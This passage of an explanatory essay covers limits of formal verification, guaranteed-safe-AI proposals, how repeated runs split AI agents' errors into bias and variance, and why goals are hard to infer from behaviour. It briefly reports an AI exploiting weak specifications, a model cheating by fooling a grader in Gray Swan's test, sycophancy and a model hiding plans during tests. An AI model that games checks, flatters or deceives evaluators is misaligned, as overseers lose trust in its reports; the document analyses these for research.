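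Monniaux and Boulmé also considered whether the proof checker might be wrong. Coq, the checker CompCert uses, has had about one critical bug a year. They think a developer is very unlikely to trigger one by accident and so prove something false about the compiler without noticing. They would rather see more work on testing the formal description against real processors.

Two correct proofs may also rest on incompatible assumptions. Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel written in C, decided against compiling it with CompCert because the two projects use different logics and might make different assumptions about what C programs mean. CompCert could then compile the kernel correctly under one interpretation of C when seL4's proof had assumed another.

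### Three verified distributed systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that each run on several computers. The computers must keep their data consistent even when messages are lost and machines crash. The rules for doing this, called protocols, are notoriously hard to program.

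The researchers spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified systems' protocols and found none. Users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year in four widely used systems without such proofs. The systems differ too much to compare their bug counts directly, but finding no protocol bugs in the verified ones is still good evidence that the proofs helped.

Fonseca and colleagues did find 16 other bugs. Eleven affected the thin layer of code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the rest of the machine. Verdi's developers had assumed that one call to the operating system would deliver a client's whole request, so the server crashed when part of it arrived late. Verdi also erased the old copy of its data before saving a new one, so a crash between the two steps lost both. Chapar's algorithms depended on a reliable network, but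 its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages.

Even code generated from the verified part could fail. If one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind and then tried to catch up, the leading server ran out of a type of memory and crashed. The proof did not cover memory use.

Three more bugs were in the verification tools, although the tools' core logic was sound. The worst was in the program that managed IronFleet's checks. If the component that searched for proofs crashed, this program could still report that the code was verified, even if the code asserted something false. The crash was easy to cause because the developers had packaged a 64-bit version of the component with 32-bit libraries.

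### When a weak specification still passes

The other two bugs concerned what the developers had chosen to prove. When a computer sends a request and gets no reply, it often sends the request again. The server should recognise the repeat, since otherwise a request to add 1 to a counter could add 2. IronFleet's server did recognise repeats, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to disable the feature, and the altered program still passed verification.

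IronFleet's developers said they already knew the specification did not cover repeated requests, and that this was consistent with their understanding of "linearizability", the property they had set out to prove. Fonseca and colleagues counted it as a bug because people who use such software generally expect protection against repeated requests. Both sides agreed about the proof and the program but disagreed about what "linearizability" means, which a proof checker cannot settle. The developers added a comment to the code to explain the limit.

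A sample program in Chapar had a simpler mistake. It was supposed to check that any user who could see a post announcing a new photo could also see the photo, but it checked the post again instead. Because this check ran only when the post was visible, it could never fail.

Such gaps are hard to see in a specification, but engineers can look for them by deliberately damaging a working program and checking whether it still passes verification. If it does, either the damaged part was unnecessary or the specification omits something. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that makes such changes at random. It exposed the known gap in IronFleet's specification after an average of 18 attempts on one function, 377 on another and 8,015 on a third. A developer has to choose which functions to test, so the tool works best when the developer already suspects where the problem is.

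### What seL4's developers assume

A project can also publish its assumptions so that others can check them. *seL4*, an early paper on the kernel, reported a proof that the C code implements an abstract specification. The proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code were correct. For some types of processor, the developers have since removed the need to assume that the compiler is correct by checking its output with automatic tools.

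seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what remains. The developers still trust about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. They assume that the hardware works as their model predicts, and that devices able to write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.

The developers of the seL4 kernel know that one of their assumptions is false. Their proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the model includes every route by which information could escape, but the model leaves out timing. A program might still learn something about a secret from how long an operation takes. The proof remains valid for the routes in the model, and a customer worried about timing knows to look for other protection. They advise anyone who doubts the kernel to examine the assumptions before the proof, because the assumptions are much more likely to cause problems.

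With a list like this, a reviewer can answer a few specific questions instead of checking many thousands of lines of code. But the list cannot include an assumption that nobody noticed. Leveson, who traces nearly all software accidents to unsafe requirements, would expect the unnoticed assumptions to matter most.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach from software to what an AI system does in the world. In this proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that holds relative to the world model.

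Part of the case for trying this is that tests are weak evidence of safety. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A self-driving car may complete a million miles safely and then become less safe because human drivers learn to behave more aggressively around it. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory helped bring the rate below 0.4 per cent a decade. They want developers of sufficiently dangerous AI to meet a similar standard, with evidence strong enough to justify high confidence.

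Their proposal responds to Smith's objection by making the world model an explicit part of the guarantee. The model should cover every future effect relevant to safety and, where possible, overestimate the danger. When nobody knows which model is right, the verifier can also work with several, or with a probability distribution over them.

That still leaves the chance that something important is missing from all the models. Let ε be the proven limit on the probability of harm if the world model is adequate, and δ the probability that it is not. Then

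P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

Suppose the verifier proves that ε is at most one in a million, but δ, the chance that the model omits something important, is 1 per cent. The combined upper limit on the risk is then about 1 per cent. Proving a limit on ε a thousand times lower would hardly change it, while halving δ would nearly halve it. The actual risk may be much lower, since an omission need not cause harm, but the proof cannot show that. Developers would have to estimate δ from experience and testing, the kinds of evidence that the proposal was meant to improve on.

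Writing the specification is just as difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system that must never take an action likely to harm a person. This requires formal definitions of harm and causation, which they accept are not easy to give in general. Definitions for a particular setting are more realistic. A rule that a robot arm must stop when a person enters a marked area is much easier to state than a rule against harm, and a proof that the arm obeys it could be useful.

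A weak specification also matters more in a capable system than in an ordinary program, because a capable system may sacrifice whatever its objective omits. A safety specification can prevent this only for the things it covers. If it limits injuries but not pollution, a system verified against it could still pollute whenever that served its objective.

### When AI writes the program and the proof

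AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs about programs as well as mathematics. This removes much of De Millo and colleagues' practical objection, since nobody has to write or read 20,000 dull lines. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

A single typo can make a statement worthless. Monniaux and Boulmé describe a developer who wants to assume that a program has a size setting, a natural number below 10, but types 0 instead of 10. No natural number is below 0, so the assumption is contradictory, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. An AI asked to prove a thousand theorems from that assumption could prove them all, along with their negations. The remedy is to prove separately that such a number exists, which takes one line if the limit is 10 and is impossible if it is 0.

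Contradictions in a specification are fairly easy to test for. A specification that is too weak is harder to detect, and an AI that searches for the easiest way to satisfy it may well find the gap. For example, if someone asks for a program that factors C into A and B, with a proof that A × B = C, a program that always returns 1 and C meets the specification and is about as short as possible. A proof checker is much harder to cheat than an ordinary set of tests, but a program can still pass it without doing the job.

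De Millo and colleagues also argued that proving a program matches its specification is useful only if people arrived at the two independently. In practice, programmers change each to fit the other. This matters more now that one AI model can write both from the same request, because it can put the same misunderstanding into both and the proof will still succeed.

Suppose the program gets one requirement in 20 wrong, and the specification has a gap that would hide such a mistake one time in 20. If these errors are independent, a hidden mistake affects 1 requirement in 400. If a fifth of the program's mistakes come from misunderstandings that also shaped the specification, the figure rises to 1 in 83. Having a different person or model write the specification would help, though Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests the errors may still not be fully independent.

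## When AI agents fail, is it through inconsistency or a wrong goal?

A proof about a program covers every run. Nobody has such a proof for an AI agent, so people judge agents by running them and counting how often they succeed. A success rate of 60 per cent can mean that the agent completes each task six times in ten, or that it always completes six tasks out of ten and never the other four. Repeating each task shows which is closer to the truth, but it doesn't show why the agent fails, and a fault in the computers that run it can produce either pattern.

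### Three faults that looked like chance

In August 2025, some people complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes this to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of the model's requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised that to 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. A separate misconfiguration gave high probabilities to tokens that should rarely have appeared in the text, so a few people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

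The remaining bug was in a compiler. Before drawing a token, Claude's software narrows the choice to the most probable tokens, and it used an approximate method to find them faster. Under certain conditions, the compiler made this method return completely wrong results, and the most probable token could be left out. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

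These were execution errors, but from outside they looked random. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run before it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Misrouting was intermittent across all users but could persist for an individual user, because a conversation that landed on the wrong server tended to stay there.

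Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Suppose a model scores 80 per cent on a test of 500 questions. The standard error of that score is about 1.8 points. If a fault affects 0.8 per cent of requests and makes every affected answer wrong, the score falls by 0.64 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic said it would start running quality tests continuously on its live systems.

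### The same agent, twenty times

Outcomes also vary when nothing is broken. Usually this is because the model draws its tokens at random, but setting the temperature to zero does not remove all of the variation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set it to zero wherever a model allowed it and still got different outcomes from identical tasks. One reason is that computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order can depend on how many other requests a chip is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the agent may then take a different route through the task.

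*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. A run passed only if the company's records ended up exactly right, with no extra changes. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5 per cent of its runs, but it passed all 20 runs on only 47.5 per cent of the tasks. Kimi-K3, a model with downloadable weights, passed 57.4 per cent of its runs and all 20 runs on 17.6 per cent of the tasks.

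These results show a lot of inconsistency, but also a lot of repetition. Opus 5's success clearly depended on the task. If it had had a 66.5 per cent chance of passing every task, it would have passed all 20 runs on about 0.03 per cent of them. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) attributed 78 per cent of the variance in the scores of one of Anthropic's Sonnet models to differences between tasks, and 22 per cent to differences between runs of the same task. The model passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time.

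Some errors recur however often the agent tries. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, 11 of 13 agents had no task in one category that they got right on all three attempts. The paper reports that the failures recurred, which the score alone does not show, because an agent that succeeded on two of three attempts would get the same score. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined 8,000 runs by four models and found that agents were more often right when they took the same steps each time. On hard tasks the relationship reversed. The grader marked 52 of the 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently on a hard task as wrong, and the paper concludes that in about 70 per cent of those 52 the model really had settled on a wrong answer.

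### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error is repeated and how much is scatter. They used a standard decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers spread around that average. Statisticians usually calculate both across many models trained on different data, but Hägele and colleagues calculated them across many runs of one trained model.

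For coding tasks, they scored each automatic test as 1 if the agent's program passed and 0 if it failed. If the agent passes a test with probability p, its error is

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

where (1 − p)² is the squared bias and p(1 − p) is the variance. Suppose three agents each face the same ten tests many times. Agent A always passes five of them and always fails the others, agent B passes every test half the time, and agent C passes every test nine times in ten.

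| Agent | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| C | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The paper calls the share in the last column "error-incoherence". On a single test it equals p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which simplifies to p, the pass rate. Agent C is the best of the three and has the highest error-incoherence.

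For multiple-choice questions, the models gave a probability for each option, and the researchers used a version of the decomposition based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It takes the geometric mean of each option's probability across runs and rescales these means to add up to 1. The bias term is the divergence of this average from the right answer, and the variance term is the typical divergence of a single run from the average. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a two-option question a probability of 0.9 in one run and 0.1 in the next. The geometric mean is 0.3 for both options, which rescales to 0.5. With natural logarithms, the bias term is 0.69 and the variance term is 0.51, so variance makes up 42 per cent of the error.

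### Longer reasoning, more scatter

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. All were current in the summer of 2025. The models answered difficult science questions from the GPQA test and general-knowledge questions from MMLU. They also attempted 500 repairs to real software from SWE-bench and answered questions about their attitudes to things like being switched off. The researchers ran each question or task at least 30 times, which was enough for stable averages over a whole test, but not necessarily for any single question.

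When they sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them, the variance share rose with length in every setting. For open-ended safety questions, which have no single right answer, they measured only how much the answers differed, and this also tended to rise with length. In one of the most extreme examples, Sonnet 4 changed its answer almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected.

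Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. Runs longer than the median for that question had a much higher variance share than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate. By contrast, telling the models to reason for longer made them more accurate and slightly lowered the variance share for all of them except Sonnet 4.

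The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. Their variance share fell with size on easy MMLU questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models followed roughly the same pattern, but the variance share of Llama 3 models did not rise on the hardest MMLU questions. In a small survey, people who ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models tended to rank the more intelligent ones as less coherent. This is much stronger evidence about how people use these words than about how machines fail.

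One experiment tried to find out whether a network learns the right goal before it learns to pursue it well. The researchers wrote a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where b is the lowest point and A sets the shape of the bowl. They generated 20,000 of the program's paths and trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to predict the next step from the current position. Each network then followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the target, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. They had learned where to go sooner than they had learned to get there dependably.

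The networks always chose the most probable digit, so variance in this experiment means scatter between starting points, not between repeated runs. They were also imitating a program that already had the right goal, so the experiment doesn't show whether a large model trained on rewards would learn the right goal equally early.

### What averaging removes

Hägele and colleagues tested averaging as a way to reduce scatter. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. If single answers vary independently with variance V, the average of E answers has variance V/E but the same expected value, so the bias does not change. The measured variance fell in proportion to 1/E. For agent B in the table, averaging ten runs would reduce the variance from 0.25 to 0.025 and leave the squared bias at 0.25. The error would fall from 0.5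 to 0.275, nearly all of it from bias.

Voting has a similar limit. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority of 101 answers is right about 98 per cent of the time. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time.

Averaging also suits answers better than actions, because an agent that has deleted a file or sent a payment usually cannot undo it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates underestimates the chance that they all fail. Repeated runs of one agent show how large this error can be. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B failed 48.3 per cent of its runs. Multiplying would put the chance of 20 failures in a row at about one in two million, but it failed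 all 20 runs on more than 10 per cent of the tasks.

### When the training objective is wrong

The most important limit on the study is one that Hägele and colleagues state themselves. They divide bias into two parts:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec

Bias_mesa is the gap between what the model does on average and what its training objective calls for, while bias_spec is the gap between that objective and what people intended. The researchers believe that bias_spec was negligible in their experiments because an answer key is very close to what an examiner wants. They worry that bias_spec would come to dominate where the training objective is badly specified. Variance and bias_mesa should shrink towards zero as models become more capable, but greater capability does not correct a bad objective.

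A perfect version of the hospital program that ranked patients by cost would have had no variance and no bias_mesa, but it would still have passed over sicker patients. We can therefore learn little about reward hacking from the study. The study concludes that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important.

Bias and variance also don't correspond neatly to wrong goals and accidents. A model that never learned a fact may give the same wrong answer every time without pursuing any goal, and a false assumption about the world can be just as persistent. An agent may also do something calculated in only a few of its runs. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs in Gray Swan's test. If those runs were spread evenly over the scenarios, about 96 per cent of the error would count as variance, including the error from runs in which the model worked out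 how to fool the grader.

### Objections and revisions

The paper and an accompanying blog post came out in February 2026 and drew sharp criticism. One objection was that variance's share of the error doesn't show how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely "incoherent" by this measure, though it would very rarely go wrong. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. Critics also noted that varied behaviour can be the best strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where opponents cannot exploit a player who chooses at random.

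The researchers accepted part of this. They had used "coherence" to mean only whether a model's errors agree from one run to the next, and they changed the term to "error-incoherence" to make that clear. But one of them argued that the model with tiny bias would be much safer, because an unintended goal that differed between copies of a model and changed over time would be harder to pursue. That argument would not hold if the training itself had rewarded the wrong goal.

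Another objection was that the trend with reasoning length is trivial, because harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. This fails as stated because the measure counts repeated mistakes as bias, so more mistakes need not mean a higher variance share, and on a single test a lower pass rate means a lower share. Comparing long and short runs on the same question also partly answers the objection. These points don't rule out a more careful version, in which a short chain of reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can make almost any of them look plausible. Long runs would then give more varied answers because of how the questions work, whatever model was answering them.

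The conclusions annoyed critics most. They complained that the abstract stressed larger models becoming more incoherent, when in most comparisons the share had stayed the same or fallen with size. They also saw no good reason to extrapolate from small networks to superintelligence. An author replied that the overall effect of size depends on how one weighs the experiments, that the effect of length was very robust, and that trends measured in small systems have often held for much larger ones. The author also apologised for the blog post, which the team had written more hastily than the paper.

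The revised post by Hägele and colleagues reports an "inconsistent relationship" between model intelligence and error-incoherence. It still presents the results as "a piece of evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. But it now adds that the coherent pursuit of badly chosen goals that people did train for "remains a problem".

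The narrower claims are better supported than the broad one. Longer runs were associated with more scattered errors on every kind of task in the study. But a model that behaved well in tests and planned to behave differently later would make few errors, scattered or systematic, during those tests. An author replied that such deception would appear as bias, which is true only if the measurements include a situation in which the model acts on its plan.

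### Scoring reliability apart from success

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency as one part of a broader assessment. Borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, they divide an agent's reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and failing tools.
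- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, and how much harm that does.

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The original airline set had 50 tasks, but they excluded 24 that contained errors. The protocol called for five runs of each task, plus runs with five paraphrases of the instructions and runs in which the researchers deliberately made tools fail.

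Over those 24 months, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Newer models were better at estimating their chance of success, but not consistently better at identifying which tasks they had failed.

An agent's outcome consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the proportion of runs in which it succeeds, and its overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always fails gets a perfect score of 1, the same as one that always succeeds.

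Rabanser and colleagues deliberately measured reliability separately from success, but this complicates comparisons over time. If an agent goes from never completing a task to completing it four times out of five, its consistency score for that task drops from 1 to 0.36. They found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest this is because larger models have more ways of solving a task. Some of the difference in outcome consistency could also come from smaller models failing the same tasks every time.

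The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. The study also excludes value alignment, with the warning that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share. An airline agent that refused every valid refund request could get a perfect score for outcome consistency.

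### What newer models do

The consistency score can be converted into the variance that Hägele and colleagues measured, because (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p). Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page of results from the same project, reports an accuracy of 79.5 per cent and an outcome consistency of 0.829 for the model. The average variance is therefore (1 − 0.829)/4, or about 0.043, compared with a failure rate of 0.205. Variance makes up about a fifth of the error, or about a quarter after correcting for the small number of runs, so most of GPT-5.5's error on these tasks recurred from run to run.

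*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides similar data on more recent models. In October 2026 it tested seven of them on 100 programming tasks, each written by an engineer who knew the software, and gave partial credit for incomplete work. Nearly every model attempted every task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 67.3 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 63.7 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance.

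GPT-6 Astra's scores varied less between runs of the same task, with an average standard deviation of 7.3 points, compared with 13.6 for Opus 5.5 and 16.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. It earned full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, while Opus 5.5 did so for 9. But Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. Someone who can check several attempts and keep the best would therefore do better with Opus 5.5, but GPT-6 Astra might be preferable if the first attempt has to be used.

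GPT-6 Astra also took far fewer steps, a median of 33 per run compared with 160 for Opus 5.5. This fits the finding that longer runs vary more, but the other models fit it less well. Gemini 3.8 Flash took the most steps but varied less than Fable 5.1. The seven models differ in many other ways, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about the effect of length itself.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of bias and variance here, if error is measured as the squared shortfall from full marks. For Opus 5.5, variance makes up between a tenth and a little over a third of the error. The range is wide because the paper gives only the average spread for each model. The ranges for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 are lower. Fable 5.1's scores vary the most between runs, but its average falls much further short of full marks, so variance is a smaller share of its error.

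Repeated failure did not always mean that a task was too hard. One task involved cancelling jobs in Asynq, a program that manages queues of work. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero on all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which did far worse than Opus 5.5 overall, averaged 75.6 per cent. Running Opus 5.5 a sixth time would probably not have helped, but switching to DeepSeek would have. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether Opus 5.5 misunderstood the software or gave the wrong priority to part of the request.

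## How can one find out which part is wrong?

Repeated failures like those of Claude Opus 5.5 on the Asynq task are hard to diagnose because a system that pursues the wrong goal skilfully can behave exactly like one that pursues the right goal badly. To tell them apart, an observer needs evidence beyond the behaviour itself, or an assumption.

### Alice's poker hand

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses the end of a poker hand between Alice and Bob to illustrate the problem. Alice has a full house and can lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice can call, in which case whoever has the better hand wins the money, or fold and let Bob win what is already on the table.

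If Alice wants money, she should call when she thinks her hand is better than Bob's. But if she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by losing as much to him as possible, she should call when she thinks his hand is better.

| | Alice thinks her hand is better | Alice thinks Bob's hand is better |
|---|---|---|
| Alice wants to win money | Call | Fold |
| Alice wants Bob to win big | Fold | Call |

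Suppose a friend who wants Alice to make money sees her fold the better hand. Alice may have the right goal but a false belief about Bob's cards, or she may be right about his cards but have the wrong goal. The fold is equally consistent with an error in her world model and an error in her objective.

Watching more hands or asking Alice might help, but *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* explains why both can fail. Alice might have played to win earlier so that Bob would enjoy beating a strong opponent, and people often lie about both poker strategy and attraction. Letting her also raise would rule out some combinations of belief and goal, but a realistic list of possible beliefs and goals would be longer.

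### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's goal into behaviour, including the person's biases and mistakes. A planner p takes a reward function R and produces a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. They assume that the observer knows π perfectly. Even then, the observer can't rule out any goal, because for every possible R there is a planner with p(R) = π, such as one that ignores R and always produces π.

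Preferring the simplest explanation, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes p and R, may not rule out absurd ones. Any explanation that fits must generate π, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of π. Some absurd explanations are barely longer than that description. One is that the person wants nothing and follows π anyway. Another is that the person only ever wants to do whatever π prescribes.

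Choosing the simplest explanation of behavior does not even distinguish a goal from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so both pairs of planner and reward produce the same behavior π. For example, a person who competently looks after their health behaves just like one who wants to be ill and always chooses the worst way to achieve it. Reversing both signs adds only a few characters to a program, so the two explanations are almost equally simple.

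A sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it must specify where people go wrong and by how much. For example, it would have to account for why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this and argue for it, but they don't prove it. The proofs also make the mild assumption that simple operations, such as changing a sign, are short in the programming language used.

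Reading Alice's decision procedure could show what she wants. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above half, she wants money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's manner and calls when that chance is below half, she wants Bob to win. But the reader has to know which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning, and the parts of a brain or a neural network aren't labeled.

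### Assumptions that break the tie

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and people could not have derived them from observation alone.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour, usually assumes noisy rationality, meaning that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ). Here Q is the action's value to the person, and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. Under this assumption, if someone chooses tea 73 per cent of the time and coffee 27 per cent, tea is worth about 1/β more to them. The assumption treats mistakes as random, so a person who makes the same mistake every day appears to want the result. *More Than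 Irrational* (2025) instead attributes mistakes to imperfect memory, which can explain some recurring ones.

With a suitable assumption, the method can be very useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate what travellers want from a route, which improved its measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. But *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that a learned reward can also reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out, so a commuter with no car may seem to prefer buses.

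Researchers make similar assumptions about AI models. When Anthropic told its research model that the target was real, the model stopped every time, which suggests that it had been acting on a false belief. That inference assumes the model acts sensibly on its beliefs. The experiment does not prove this reasonable assumption, because a complete policy π already includes what the model does after someone corrects it.

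Even sycophancy, which looks like a clear case of a wrong objective, can have another cause. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) shows mathematically that an agent can rationally choose flattery if it has a false model of how its answers earn rewards. For some prompts, this is true even if honesty would earn the reward more often.

### When the assumption is slightly wrong

Suppose a person looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a small reward nearby, unaware of a larger one further off. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude the person doesn't value the larger reward much. In simulations of such people, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that using the wrong model of their irrationality harmed inference about what they value far more than the irrationality itself did.

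Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied errors in the discount rate γ, the number by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay. They proved that if the assumed rate is wrong by any amount, however small, the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one.

The potential Φ from the boat race helps explain this. Suppose the person's true rate is 0.98 and the observer assumes 0.99. Adding 0.98Φ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the person's reward does not change their behavior, so the observer infers the same goal with or without the addition. At the observer's rate, however, the addition matters because each visit to a state with Φ = 1,000 subtracts 10 points. The inferred goal must therefore be badly wrong in at least one of the two cases. By contrast, a wrong β does no harm in this analysis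 because it changes only the scale of the reward.

These are worst cases. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also constructed tiny biases that cause huge errors, but they proved that under a smoothness condition

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The divergence measures how far the model's predictions are from what the person does, and c is larger when behaviour makes similar rewards easier to tell apart. Halving the divergence halves the limit. In their experiments, which included data from real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward. But the proof assumes that only one reward fits the data, and Skalse and Abate point out that this is rarely true.

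The choice of assumption about people's behaviour also matters. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that a method that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no departure from it, while one that assumes noisy rationality tolerates many kinds of departure. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers people who are only slightly mistaken about their goal. It found that if one reward close to the true one explains their behaviour in every environment, the inferred reward works about as well in new environments as the people themselves do.

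### Checking the execution

Engineers investigating a machine have some advantages over Alice's friend. They usually know the training target, and they can rerun the machine on the same or altered inputs. A hypothetical hospital tool shows how much this helps.

Every hour, the tool estimates each patient's chance of a transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, and it alerts a nurse if the chance is above 10 per cent. In one year, 500 patients became dangerously ill on the wards. The tool gave a timely alert for 300 of them, and the hospital wants to know why it missed the other 200.

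The engineers run each missed patient's record 20 times through the server that originally scored it. The scores never change, which makes an intermittent fault unlikely but does not rule out a permanent one. The engineers then recompute the scores on another machine with separately written software. Thirty scores rise, 20 of them to above 10 per cent. All 30 records had gone through the same server, which had a damaged copy of the network's weights.

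A language model's answers differ between runs even when nothing is broken, so engineers should compare its token probabilities instead of its text. Repeating a calculation on a second machine can also miss a fault that both machines share. A second Patriot missile computer would have reproduced the first one's clock error, but a calculation with more digits would have exposed it.

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault, for example by disconnecting a sensor or changing a stored number, and check whether the system handles it. Feeding MCAS a false angle-of-attack reading in the simulator would have been such a test. At the hospital, the engineers damage the weights on a spare server and no alarm goes off, which explains how the real fault went unnoticed for a year. Fault injection tests only the faults someone thinks of, and it cannot show how often they occur in practice.

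### Checking the world model

The engineers next compare the tool's predictions with what happened. In the surgical wards, it gave 2,000 patients an average 4 per cent chance of transfer to intensive care, which implies about 80 transfers. There were actually 170. On the other wards, the numbers matched.

The engineers change one input at a time to find the cause. The biggest effect comes from lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. At the hospital that supplied the training data, doctors ordered a lactate test when they were worried, so a missing result was a good sign. In these surgical wards, the laboratory runs the test only in the morning, so a missing result may just mean that it is afternoon. The laboratory measures lactate in stored blood samples, and the engineers add the results to the records.

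| Change | Missed patients who now score above 10 per cent |
|---|---|
| Undamaged weights only | 20 |
| Lactate results only | 80 |
| Both | 110 |

Ten patients needed both changes, and an engineer who tried only one at a time would have missed them.

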